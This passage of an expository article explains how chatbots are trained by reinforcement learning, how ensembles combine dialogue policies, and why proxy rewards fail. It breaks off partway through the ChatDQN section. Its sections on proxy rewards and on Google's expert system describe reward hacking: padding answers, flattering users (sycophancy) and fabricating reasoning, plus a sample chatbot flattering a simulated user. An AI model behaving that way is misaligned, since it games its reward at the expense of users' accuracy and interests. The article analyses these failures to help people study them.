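# Ensembles of reinforcement-learned chatbots and the problem of choosing their reward

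## How a chatbot is trained by reward

A chatbot is a program that converses with people in ordinary language. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error. The chatbot produces replies, and a training procedure gives them a number, called the reward, then adjusts the chatbot to make replies with high rewards more likely. Some research groups and companies train several models, called members, and combine them into an ensemble. A combination rule turns the members' outputs into a single reply or score. Members can be whole chatbots, reply generators with a trained selector above them, or models that only score what other models have written.

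A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, which can serve as the reward, but a casual conversation produces no score. The developers of all these systems therefore have to supply a score themselves, as a proxy for the quality of the conversation, which they cannot measure.

### A conversation as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning treats a conversation as a sequence of choices. The state is the dialogue so far. The action is the chatbot's next reply. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action given the state. After each action, the chatbot receives a reward, which is often zero, and the user's answer produces the next state.

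Training aims at the return, the sum of rewards over the whole conversation, with later rewards usually counting for less:

$$R = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward for the first reply and $r_2$ is the reward for the second. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, from 0, where only the next reply's reward counts, to 1, where all rewards count equally.

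Training takes later turns into account because the response that pleases a user most now may lead to a worse conversation. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a user who asks to talk about politics. A policy that maximized only the next reward would always tell a political joke, which may please the user for one turn but then disappoint them when the chatbot is unable to debate. A short news item pleases less at first, but it may lead the user to ask factual questions, which the chatbot handles better.

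### Learning the value of a reply

Q-learning, one of the two main families of method, has the chatbot estimate an action value for each reply: the return it can expect if it gives that reply now and chooses as well as it can afterwards. The usual symbol is $Q(s,a)$, for state $s$ and action $a$. After each turn the procedure corrects its estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\right]$$

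The reward just received is $r$, the new state is $s'$, and the maximum is the value of the best reply available in that state. The bracket is the gap between the value estimated from this reward and new state and the previous estimate. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much of that gap each step closes.

The rewards in this version of the politics example are invented. The joke earns 1, and every possible reply on the next turn earns 0. The news item earns 0.4, the user then asks a factual question, and the right answer earns 1. We set $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and every value starts at zero. Each round has one conversation down each path.

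| Round | Value of the joke | Value of the news item | Value of the factual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| after many | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

In round 2, for instance, the news item's value rises from 0.20 to $0.20 + 0.5 \times (0.4 + 0.9 \times 0.50 - 0.20) = 0.525$. The 0.50 is the value learned for the factual answer in round 1. Some credit for the second turn thus passes back to the first, and by round 4 the news item has a higher value than the joke.

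The outcome depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the news item is worth $0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9$ and the joke stays ahead; the two are worth the same at $\gamma = 0.6$. Serban and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 in their Q-learning runs. Choosing $\gamma$ therefore partly decides what the chatbot is for, even though it looks like a technical setting.

A table like this one is enough for toy problems, and the update provably converges to the true values if every action is tried repeatedly in every state. There are too many possible dialogues to tabulate, so chatbot builders use a neural network to estimate $Q$ and adjust its weights to reduce the square of the bracket. *Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots* (Cuayáhuitl, Lee and colleagues, 2019) uses the standard method. The program stores past turns and learns from random batches of them, computes its targets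 with an older copy of the network so that they do not shift at every step, and sometimes picks a reply at random to see what reward it gets.

Policy-gradient training, the other main family, skips the action values and adjusts the policy directly. The policy assigns a probability to each possible reply and draws one. Once the return $R$ is in, the procedure changes the network's weights $\theta$ by

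$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the reply it chose, and the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which the weights must move to raise it. A large return means a large push towards the same reply next time. Implementations often subtract a running average of past returns from $R$, as in *What's to know?* (2018), a paper on programs that ask questions to identify an object, so that a worse-than-average conversation makes its replies less likely.

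Policy gradients suit a model that can already write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (2016) explains that a network trained on human text to produce plausible sentences can serve as the starting policy unchanged, whereas Q-learning needs the network to output expected returns, which are on a completely different scale. However, Cuayáhuitl and colleagues point out that policy-gradient methods give noisy estimates, use data inefficiently and can converge to a local optimum.

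Developers of current assistants mostly train them on a simplified version of the reinforcement learning problem, which Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The model receives a prompt from a dataset and writes one reply, the whole reply gets one score, and the episode ends. The reply does not affect the next prompt, and there is usually no discounting. Versions with several turns exist, but in the one-turn version only the score can account for how the conversation will go later.

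### Why open conversation is a hard case

The Q-learning formula takes a maximum over all possible next actions. A board game's legal moves can be listed, but a chatbot has far too many possible replies. A vocabulary of 10,000 words yields $10^{40}$ strings of ten words, and even if only one in a trillion trillion makes sense, that leaves $10^{16}$. A Q-learning chatbot therefore needs a shorter list, made by grouping similar sentences or by having other programs propose a handful of candidates. Policy-gradient methods don't need to list every reply, but they still learn only about the replies they try.

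The missing score is the worse problem. By contrast, a program that books restaurant tables can be scored at the end of the call with a few lines of code, which award 1 if the reservation matches the restaurant, hour and number of guests the customer asked for, and 0 if it doesn't. Early work on reinforcement learning for dialogue concentrated on such requests, and *Recent advances in conversational NLP* (2019) describes its goal as maximising the reward for fulfilling users' requests.

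The difference between bookings and small talk is one of degree. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, list even ordering food among the tasks that come without a ready-made reward function, and somebody does have to write the check that determines the reward. That check can also be too narrow: a booking program with the reward just described loses nothing if it fails to mention that the kitchen closes at nine. Still, people can agree on most of what belongs in the check for a booking, which they can't do for small talk. *A Study on Dialogue Reward Prediction for Open-Ended Conversational Agents* (2018) found it unclear which reward function was best for chatbots, and *Dynamic Planning in Open-Ended Dialogue using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) still counted designing suitable ones among the field's difficulties.

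User ratings are of limited help in training because one rating covers perhaps twenty replies, and the training procedure has to work out which of them contributed to it (the credit assignment problem). The rating is also hard to predict from the dialogue. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017), the longer technical report by Serban's group, calls learning to predict a user's score for a whole conversation "very difficult" and says that estimating the reward of a single turn would likely be hard too.

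### Proxy rewards and what goes wrong with them

A proxy reward is a measurable reward used in place of something that can't be measured directly. For a chatbot, that is, or should be, user benefit, meaning what serves the user's interests over time, which can differ from what the user clicks on, rates highly or returns to. Thumbs-up clicks and engagement are both proxy rewards. Engagement is how long and how often people use the chatbot. Developers may measure it by messages per conversation or by retention, the share of new users who are still using the chatbot a given number of days later. Companies often compare two versions of a chatbot with an A/B test, which assigns users to the versions at random. This is a sound way to learn which version scores higher on the chosen measure, but it doesn't show whether the measure was a good one.

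Many systems train the chatbot on scores from a reward model rather than directly on human ratings. A reward model learns to predict the reward or preference that people would give a reply. Typically, raters choose between two answers to the same question, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. In the usual formulation, a one-point lead means the model predicts that raters would choose that answer about 73% of the time.

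Developers can train a policy against the reward model or use best-of-N selection. In best-of-N, the chatbot writes, say, 16 answers to a question about a sore knee, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) contrasts training with best-of-N, which uses the reward model only when the chatbot replies and leaves the policy unchanged.

Training does change the policy, and since every reward model has errors, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a policy which maximises the score alone may exploit them. The usual precaution is a KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, whose measure of the difference between two probability distributions it uses). It is a deduction from the reward that grows as the policy $\pi$ moves away from the model it started from, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

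$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

with $x$ the prompt, $y$ the reply and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Suppose a reply that opens with a compliment had a probability of 1% in the original model and has 50% now. Its contribution to the deduction is $\beta \log(0.50/0.01)$, about 0.39 at $\beta = 0.1$. The drift towards compliments stops where the extra score no longer pays for the extra deduction.

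Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that do not improve, or that worsen, what it stands for. A chatbot hacks its reward when it pads its answers because raters took length for thoroughness, or when it praises a bad business plan. The second is an example of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats both padding and sycophancy as ways of exploiting the gap between the true objective and the proxy. It also finds reward hacking when rewards come from automatic checks, since a model can guess the right final answer and make up the reasoning.

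*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Its example is a robot cleaning a house with three equally important rooms. Rewarding the robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on that reward while leaving the owner worse off. Rewarding it for the attic alone is unsafe, because cleaning just the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. What a proxy leaves out is harmless only if it is small compared with what the proxy includes, and a thumbs-up leaves out a great deal. The paper's general result is that if policies may choose at random with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only when either it or the true reward gives every policy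 the same value.

That theorem is about what could happen, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definition conservative because a hackable proxy might still be safe under limited optimisation. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that a reward which never tracked the goal was never a proxy, so pursuing it should not count as hacking. Both points matter for chatbots, whose rewards mostly track something users want, up to a point.

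Overoptimisation is what lies beyond that point: the stage of training or selection at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. A little pressure towards longer answers may remove curt, useless ones, and further pressure produces essays in reply to yes-or-no questions. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a large reward model in the role of the human judges and smaller reward models, trained on its verdicts, as proxies. For best-of-N selection the true score followed the curve

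$$R(d) = d\,(p - q\,d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL distance from the original policy, and $p$ and $q$ are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d = p/2q$ and is back where it began at $d = p/q$. The KL penalty did not raise the true score attainable at a given distance; its effect was like that of stopping the training early, though the result may depend on their particular settings. Leaving the policy unchanged is no protection either. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same kind of decline under best-of-N selection, and a more pronounced one when the reward model had noisy labels or less data to learn from.

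### Pursuing a reward and choosing one

Leike and colleagues divide the training problem into learning what to achieve and learning how to achieve it. The reward defines the goal, and the policy is the learned way of pursuing it. An ensemble of policies addresses the second part. If every member is rewarded for conversation length, a good combination rule will more reliably find replies that prolong conversations than any one member could.

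Ensembles of reward models look like an exception, since they produce the reward itself. Write the score that member $i$ gives a reply as

$$\hat r_i = r^{*} + b + e_i,$$

where $r^{*}$ is the reply's true worth, $b$ an error that all the members share and $e_i$ an error peculiar to that member. Averaging $N$ members with independent errors divides the variance of the $e_i$ part by $N$. It does nothing to $b$. If all of them learned from raters who enjoyed flattery, the average is a more precise estimate of how much those raters would enjoy being flattered. Taking the lowest score is more cautious, but as *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes, it prevents overoptimisation so long as at least one member does not overestimate the reply, and a large enough $b$ makes every member overestimate it.

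An ensemble can therefore reduce errors in optimizing a reward, but it does not by itself change what the reward measures. The chatbots and experiments that follow can be checked against this claim. Ensembles can still help users as long as the reward remains a good proxy for user benefit, since optimizing it better then benefits them too. The claim is less certain for ensembles whose members learned from different rewards, because the mixture may optimize for something that no member optimizes for alone. The claim would be wrong if adding members, with the reward held fixed, reliably improved a chatbot in some respect that the reward leaves out.

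## Rules for combining several dialogue policies

An ensemble of three chatbots can send three different replies to the same message, depending on the rule that combines them. The rule's inputs depend on how the developers built the ensemble. Dialogue researchers have used three designs.

In a committee, every member is a complete policy with its own estimate of each reply's value, and a rule merges their choices. In a selector system, several generators propose replies and one trained selector picks among them, so the generators need not estimate values. MILABOT, which Serban's group built for Amazon's Alexa, was a selector system. In the third design, several networks estimate the action values of a single policy, mainly to avoid overestimating them.

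### The rules and a worked example

Wiering and van Hasselt (2008), in *Ensemble Algorithms in Reinforcement Learning*, combined quite different learning algorithms that had all learned from the same experience. Each algorithm arrived at its own policy, and a rule such as majority voting turned these into the final one. Later work added more rules. To compare them, suppose three members have estimated the action values of three possible replies, x, y and z:

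| Member | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 9 |

Some rules need probabilities instead of values. The usual conversion is the Boltzmann distribution,

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(Q_i(s,a)/\tau)}{\sum_b \exp(Q_i(s,b)/\tau)},$$

where $Q_i$ is member $i$'s estimate and $\tau$ is a temperature. A low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the member's best reply, and a high one spreads it almost evenly. With $N$ members, the rules and their results are:

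| Rule | Formula | Reply chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | $\arg\max_a$ of the number of members whose best reply is $a$ | x, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Rank voting | $\arg\max_a \sum_i \rho_i(a)$, with $\rho_i = 3$ for member $i$'s best reply, then 2 and 1 | x, with 7 points against 6 and 5 |
| Averaging | $\arg\max_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_i Q_i(s,a)$ | y, with 4 against 3.33 and 3 |
| Boltzmann addition | $\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \pi_i(a \mid s)$ | x most often, at $\tau = 1$ |
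| Boltzmann multiplication | $\pi(a \mid s) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(a \mid s)$ | y most often |
| Highest single estimate | $\arg\max_a \max_i Q_i(s,a)$ | z, with 9 |
| Highest predicted score | $i^* = \arg\max_i \hat R_i$, then $\arg\max_a Q_{i^*}(s,a)$ | z, if C has the highest score |
| Learned gate | $\arg\max_a \sum_i g_i(s)\,Q_i(s,a)$, with weights $g_i(s)$ that sum to 1 | depends on the weights |
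| Random member each turn | draw $i$ at random, then $\arg\max_a Q_i(s,a)$ | x two times in three, otherwise z |

Averaging picks a reply, y, that no member ranks first. If all three members learned from the same reward, y is a safe compromise. If A and B learned to make users laugh and C learned to prolong conversations, neither reward alone would have led to y, so in this case the combination rule helps decide what the chatbot pursues.

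Multiplying C's values by ten doesn't change the votes, but the averages become 3.3, 16 and 30, so z wins under averaging. Averaging therefore requires members' values to be on a common scale, which is rare when the members were trained on different rewards. Voting doesn't require a common scale, but it cannot distinguish a slight preference from a strong one. *Ensembles of Neural Networks for Robust Reinforcement Learning* found majority voting superior to averaging on one reinforcement learning benchmark, but the benchmark did not involve dialogue, and no general theorem favours either method.

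Multiplying the members' Boltzmann probabilities adds the exponents, so the product is proportional to $\exp(\sum_i Q_i(s,a)/\tau)$ and the most probable reply is always the one with the highest average. In the example, y gets 84% of the probability at $\tau = 1$. Adding the probabilities works like voting at low temperatures, where each member puts almost all its probability on one reply, and like averaging at high ones. It gives x 49%, y 18% and z 33% at $\tau = 1$, while y is narrowly ahead at $\tau = 10$. Multiplication penalizes a reply more heavily when even one member gives it almost no probability. Both A and B do this to z, which gets 4% under multiplication, whereas under addition most of its 33% comes from C alone.

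A learned gate is a small network that takes the conversation as input and outputs a weight for each member. Let $w$ be C's weight, with A and B sharing the rest. The gate picks x if $w$ is below 0.2, y if it is between 0.2 and 0.44, and z if it is higher. Training can make $w$ large in conversations where C does well and small elsewhere. The random rule, which the Chai platform's Blended system uses, needs no training. In the example, Blended would never send y.

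### Overestimates and diversity

If all three replies are really worth 4, then A and B overestimate x by 1, C overestimates z by 5, and the highest-estimate rule picks z because its error is the largest. This problem gets worse as the ensemble grows. If each estimate is the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the largest of three estimates exceeds the true value by 0.85$\sigma$ on average, and the largest of a hundred by 2.5$\sigma$.

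Cuayáhuitl and colleagues use a similar rule for their hundred agents. A separate function predicts the reward of each agent's whole dialogue, and the agent with the highest prediction supplies the reply. The agents no longer score themselves, but an overestimate by the predictor can still determine which one is chosen.

Q-learning has the same problem within a single policy, because its update takes a maximum over estimated values. *Ensemble Bootstrapping for Q-Learning* (2021) describes the resulting upward bias as a well-known property. One remedy, Double Q-learning, keeps two estimates and uses one to pick the action and the other to value it, so that an error that makes an action look best does not also inflate its value. Another is to take the lowest of several estimates for each action. In the example, the lowest values are 0, 4 and 0, so the policy picks y.

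However, the highest estimate may also be right. C could be the only member trained on conversations like this one, in which case its 9 is more reliable than the zeros from A and B. The table of values doesn't show whether this is the case.

Diversity matters for a similar reason. If the members' errors all have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

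$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right).$$

Averaging divides the variance by $N$ when errors are independent ($\rho = 0$), but with $\rho = 0.5$ even a hundred members leave slightly more than half of it. Correlated errors also make voting less useful. If three members each pick the better of two replies 70% of the time, their majority is correct 78% of the time when their mistakes are independent, and 70% when they always err together. In the example, A and B agree exactly, and if one is practically a copy of the other, the vote for x is effectively one against one.

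Developers get diversity by training members on different data, with different algorithms or with networks of different shapes.

### A committee of booking policies

*Policy Committee for Adaptation in Multi-Domain Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Gašić, Mrkšić and colleagues, 2015) describes a committee in which each member outputs a measure of its certainty. The Cambridge group wanted one telephone system to find restaurants, hotels and laptops, with few training dialogues in each domain. The actions were moves such as asking for a price range, and there were few enough of them for ordinary value learning.

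Each member models its action values as a Gaussian process, a statistical method that returns a mean estimate and a variance for every action in every state. The variance is large where the member has seen little relevant data. A rule known as the Bayesian committee machine then combines the means $\bar Q_i$ and variances $\Sigma_i$ of the $M$ members:

$$\bar Q = \Sigma \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{\bar Q_i}{\Sigma_i}, \qquad \frac{1}{\Sigma} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{1}{\Sigma_i} - \frac{M-1}{k}.$$

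Each member counts in proportion to its certainty. The last term corrects for the members' shared prior assumption, with mean 0 and variance $k$, which the sum would otherwise include $M$ times.

This rule can settle the earlier example once there are variances to go with it. Let $k = 10$, and let A and B have a variance of 1 and C a variance of 9. The committee then values x at 5.2, y at 4.4 and z at 0.5, and picks x. Swap the variances, so that C is the well-informed member, and the values become 1.1, 4.8 and 8.8, and z wins. (The committee values y at more than 4 although every member says 4, because each member's estimate was already pulled towards the prior's zero.)

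The members also had to share a description of the conversation, even though their domains have different properties, such as cuisine for restaurants and battery rating for laptops. The system ranks the properties in each domain by normalised entropy, a measure of how much an answer would narrow the search. If no restaurant in the database allows children, for example, that property scores zero because asking about it would not narrow the search. The system then matches properties across domains by rank, so that whether a restaurant welcomes children corresponds to whether a laptop is for business use. A policy mostly needs to know which question is worth asking next, and the ranking captures that without manual mapping.

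Gašić and colleagues trained the policies on a simulated user whose input was wrong 15% of the time. The reward was −1 for every turn and +20 for a successful dialogue. They trained ten policies for each method and tested each on 1,000 dialogues per domain. With 250 training dialogues per domain, the success rates in per cent were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals of just under one point either way:

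| Method | Laptops, 6 properties | Restaurants | Laptops, 11 properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on its own domain only | 72.6 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| One generic policy trained on all domains | 79.4 | 72.0 | 70.9 |
| Generic and own-domain policy, highest value wins | 78.9 | 70.1 | 70.2 |
| The same pair, values scaled by likelihood | 81.9 | 75.4 | 72.2 |
| The same pair, Bayesian rule | 84.3 | 73.8 | 69.1 |
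| One member per domain, Bayesian rule | 83.0 | 76.6 | 77.1 |
| One policy with three times the data from its own domain | 80.4 | 77.0 | 77.3 |

Taking the highest value did worse than the generic policy alone in all three columns, though only the restaurant gap is clearly larger than the noise. Adding a second policy therefore did not help until the rule took account of certainty. The two policies gave mixed results under the Bayesian rule, perhaps because the generic policy had already learned from the specialist's data, so their errors were hardly independent. The committee with one member per domain matched or beat a policy trained on three times as many dialogues from the right domain.

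The committee's lead over the own-domain policy shrank with more data. At 2,500 dialogues per domain, the committee succeeded in 87.2% of the harder laptop dialogues and the own-domain policy in 84.6%. Adding a member from a related domain helped more than adding one from a distant domain. On restaurants, the restaurant member alone reached 80.0%, compared with 84.6% when the laptop member was added, 86.5% when the hotel member was added instead, and 88.3% with both.

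The group also trained policies with people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who phoned the system with set tasks. *Policy committee for adaptation in multi-domain spoken dialogue systems* reports in its abstract that this trial confirmed the improvement over a single policy. A neural network predicted whether each call had succeeded, and that prediction served as the reward, so even a booking system relied on a proxy reward once real callers used it. Code for the committee is still available in the *Policy module* of PyDial, a toolkit for building dialogue systems.

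The gains here probably benefited users, because the reward was close to what callers want. The committee optimized that reward with less data, and there is no sign that it changed the system's purpose.

### Google's experts and dialogue manager

Casual conversation has no short list of moves. *A Mixture-of-Expert Approach to RL-based Dialogue Management* (Chow, Tulepbergenov and colleagues, 2022) creates one by having specialised generators propose replies. In this Google system, an "expert" produces whole replies, whereas in current language models the term usually refers to a sub-network inside one model that processes individual words or word pieces.

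The team first trained a general language model on human conversations. It turns the dialogue so far into a list of numbers, draws a random point near a position computed from that list, and decodes the point into a reply. Different points give different replies, and an expert is a learned tendency to draw points from a particular region. The experts share the rest of the network, so they are easy to add or remove.

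Each expert has its own reward. Six of the rewards come from a classifier that scores text for positive sentiment, negative sentiment, joy, optimism, anger and sadness. The others reward asking questions, matching the user's mood and introducing new subjects. Experts maximise only the immediate reward, with a discount factor of 0, and the dialogue manager does the planning. The manager takes the conversation and the proposed replies as input, learns which proposal leads to the highest return, and selects it.

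The manager's reward was the user's mood. If $\ell$ is the classifier's score for the user's next message, from −1 to 1, and $\bar\ell$ is a weighted average over the conversation so far, the reward is

$$r = 0.75\,\ell + 0.25\,(\ell - \bar\ell).$$

When a user goes from an average score of −0.2 to a message scored 0.4, the manager receives a reward of 0.45. DialoGPT, a language model trained on Reddit discussions, simulated the user, and conversations lasted at most five turns.

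On Reddit data, the average user sentiment was −0.05 with the general model alone and 0.12 with the best dialogue manager, which was trained using a learned model of the user. Three earlier reinforcement learning methods scored −0.26, 0.03 and 0.05. Their sentences were also less natural as measured by a separate language model, which supports the argument against using reinforcement learning to choose individual words. However, the comparison is flawed because Chow and colleagues trained the earlier methods on a mixture of user sentiment and desirable features of the chatbot's own replies, then compared all the systems on user sentiment. Part of the dialogue manager's lead may therefore come from training on a single goal rather than from the experts.

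Gupta, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mixture-of-Expert Dialogue Management*, asked which learning method best trains the manager from stored conversations alone. Overestimation is more dangerous in this setting, called offline learning, because the chatbot can't correct its estimates by trying the replies it overvalues. Ten generators, including the general model, each proposed five replies per turn. The manager chose among the fifty with probability proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$, so it usually sent the reply with the highest value.

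They compared standard methods with three designed for combining experts. SAIQL learns values from the experts' actual proposals. FtLE estimates a separate value for each expert, assuming that expert will also write every later reply. MoE-VRL estimates the value of choosing an expert now and the best available expert on each later turn. The first two columns below give mean returns over 100 simulated conversations when the manager could also consult a model that predicts the user's next message. The last column gives human raters' scores for positive sentiment.

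| Method | Reddit | Film dialogue | Raters (Reddit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next reward only, no planning | 4.30 | 1.30 | not rated |
| EnsQ (several value estimates, lowest counts) | 4.06 | 0.21 | not rated |
| IQL (best standard planner) | 4.25 | 1.47 | 0.72 |
| SAIQL | 4.65 | 2.61 | 0.57 |
| FtLE | 4.59 | 3.51 | 0.76 |
| MoE-VRL | 4.46 | 3.62 | 0.70 |

EnsQ, the design with one policy and several value estimates, did poorly. Gupta and colleagues suggest that it had become too conservative. It also drew heavily on a few experts, whereas IQL and MoE-VRL spread their choices more widely. But variety alone does not explain the results, because MoE-VRL scored far above IQL on film dialogue even though their choices were similarly balanced.

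A manager that ignored everything after the next message did about as well as IQL, so the standard methods had not learned to plan, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Only the three methods built around the experts beat this manager. They did so by a wide margin on film dialogue, but by at most about two standard errors on Reddit.

The human ratings are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. It says that the expert-based methods seem to do better with raters, but only FtLE scored above IQL, by 0.04, while SAIQL and MoE-VRL scored below it on both sentiment and fluency. With roughly a hundred ratings per method and standard deviations near 0.5, a difference of 0.04 could easily be due to chance. SAIQL had the highest simulated return on Reddit but the lowest human score of the four rated methods in the table. The raters read saved conversations between the chatbot and a simulated user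 and judged whether the conversations were cheerful and made sense, so the ratings don't measure whether talking to the chatbot helps people.

The Reddit returns may also be close to the maximum. Five rewards of at most 1, discounted at 0.8 as in the paper's formula, total at most 3.36, so the reported figures must be undiscounted sums or come from scores on a wider scale. If they are undiscounted, 4.65 out of 5 means the simulated user sounded delighted almost all the time. In one sample conversation, the MoE-VRL chatbot calls the user "a trustworthy and generous person", and the simulated user thanks it twice, in the same words, for being interesting. Flattery is an obvious way to earn this reward, though one sample can't show how often this happened.

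These models had only tens of millions of parameters, and some of their replies barely make sense. Larger models would fix the fluency but would not change the reward.

### Routing and weight averaging

Asking every member for a reply on every turn is expensive when the members are large language models. Routing avoids the expense by choosing a member before anyone has written anything. A router reads the user's message $x$ and picks the model $i$ with the highest

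$$\hat q_i(x) - \lambda c_i,$$

where $\hat q_i(x)$ is the predicted quality of that model's answer, $c_i$ its cost, and $\lambda$ the price put on cost. If a small model has a predicted quality of 0.80 at cost 1 and a large one 0.86 at cost 10, then with $\lambda = 0.01$ the small model answers, by 0.79 to 0.76.

A router is thus a learned gate that gives all the weight to one member. Unlike Google's dialogue manager, it cannot compare replies, so it has to judge a question's difficulty from the question alone. It also needs a measure of quality. A router trained on users' votes will send each message to the model whose answers users prefer for similar messages, which may not be the model that is most often right.

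Weight averaging merges the members into one network. Developers fine-tune several copies of the same starting model, perhaps with different rewards, and average the copies' weights:

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i, \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1.$$

Combining the members' weights into one network produces a policy that takes no more compute to run than a single member. This method requires networks with the same architecture. It works best when they have stayed close to shared initial weights, because otherwise the same weight can have unrelated functions in two networks.

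When fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, the method has a simple link to the earlier rules. A language model computes a score for each possible next word and converts the scores to probabilities with the Boltzmann formula. Small changes in the weights change the scores almost in proportion, so averaging the weights approximately averages the scores. Averaging the scores is equivalent to multiplying the members' probabilities, each raised to the power $\lambda_i$, and rescaling. If the values in the worked example are used as scores and the three members have equal weight, y gets the highest probability, 53%. As with the earlier averaging rule, the merged model can give the highest probability to an option that no member would have put first.

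When the copies learned from different rewards, the $\lambda_i$ set the balance between those rewards after training. A developer with one copy tuned for brevity and another for thoroughness can try several mixtures without retraining either, but still needs a way to decide which mixture is best for users.

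## One hundred chatbots trained on clustered conversations

Heriberto Cuayáhuitl of the University of Lincoln and a team at Samsung Research sorted a collection of human small talk into a hundred groups of similar conversations and trained one small chatbot on each. They call these agents ChatDQN, after the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates action values. Another network predicts how well each agent is doing, and the agent with the highest prediction supplies the reply. The reward requires no ratings. An agent earns a point for choosing the reply that a person gave at that moment in a recorded conversation and loses a point for choosing any other.

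Most earlier work on reinforcement learning for casual chat used policy gradients, because Q-learning needs a finite list of actions. Cuayáhuitl's team wanted to build such a list automatically from raw text. They concluded that an ensemble is "essential for improved performance over using a single agent". Their ensemble won by a wide margin, but the experiment doesn't show whether the improvement came from the hundred agents or from the network that chooses among them.

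### From raw text to a hundred agents

The conversations come from Persona-Chat, a dataset that Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*. They paired crowdworkers at random, gave each a character sketch of about five sentences, and asked them to chat and get to know each other. ChatDQN's agents receive the conversation but not the sketches, so they often lack information about the person they replace, such as whether that person keeps dogs or hates Mexican food.

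Cuayáhuitl and colleagues report 17,877 dialogues with 131,438 turns for training, and 999 dialogues with 7,801 turns for testing. *Partner Matters!* (2021), a later paper on the same dataset, reports 8,939 training conversations with exactly half as many turns (65,719), and a public validation set with 7,801 turns. ChatDQN's training set therefore almost certainly contains each conversation twice, once from each speaker's side, and its test set is the validation set. The test is still fair because the agents did not train on the validation conversations.

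The first step turns sentences into numbers. Each word has a ready-made vector of 100 numbers from GloVe, a public collection in which words with related meanings have similar vectors. A sentence $l$ with $N_l$ words gets the average of its word vectors $c_j$:

$$\mathbf{x}_l = \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{j=1}^{N_l} c_j.$$

Averaging discards word order, so "my dog chased your cat" and "your cat chased my dog" come out identical.

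Next, the K-means++ algorithm sorts the sentences into 100 clusters. It picks 100 starting points, assigns each sentence to the nearest one, moves each point to the average of its sentences, and repeats. One cluster is mostly about food, another is mostly about pets, and a third is largely greetings and questions like "how are you?". The sorting is rough (the food cluster includes "i do a pet fish"), but the team judged the clusters reasonable on inspection. Each cluster is an action, meaning a type of sentence the agent could send next, and the agent's network outputs a value for each action.

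A second round of clustering sorts whole dialogues by the types of sentences they contain. It also produces 100 groups, with about 179 dialogues each on average, and a separate agent trains on each group. All the agents have the same design, a recurrent network with 2.53 million weights that processes up to 25 sentence vectors in order and carries a summary forward from each to the next. The team tried three versions of deep Q-learning on a single agent. The plain version did about as well as Double Q-learning and better than the third, so they used it throughout.

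A turn then goes as follows:

1. The program adds the partner's next recorded line to the conversation.
2. It assembles 20 candidate replies: the one the human gave and 19 drawn at random from other dialogues.
3. It looks up each candidate's cluster, and the agent picks the cluster with the highest action value among those present.
4. If several candidates belong to that cluster, the program draws one of them at random.
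5. The agent receives its reward, and the program moves on to the partner's next line.

All the sentences in a cluster share one action value, so an agent can learn that a remark about pets should come next but not which remark. The pet cluster contains both "do you have pets?" and "sadly, no. my dogs and i are in ohio", so the agent treats a question and a possible answer to it as the same action.

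This reduces accuracy, though probably not by much. If the 19 wrong candidates were spread evenly across the clusters, an agent that always chose the right cluster would pick the right sentence about 91% of the time. Real clusters differ in size, which lowers this maximum, but hardly to the 32% that the ensemble reached.

### Plus one for the human's reply

The team calls its reward human-likeness. For a chosen reply $a$ it is

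$$r(a) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the human gave reply } a \text{ at this point,} \\ -1 & \text{if } a \text{ comes from another dialogue,} \end{cases}$$

and a dialogue's reward is the sum over its turns.

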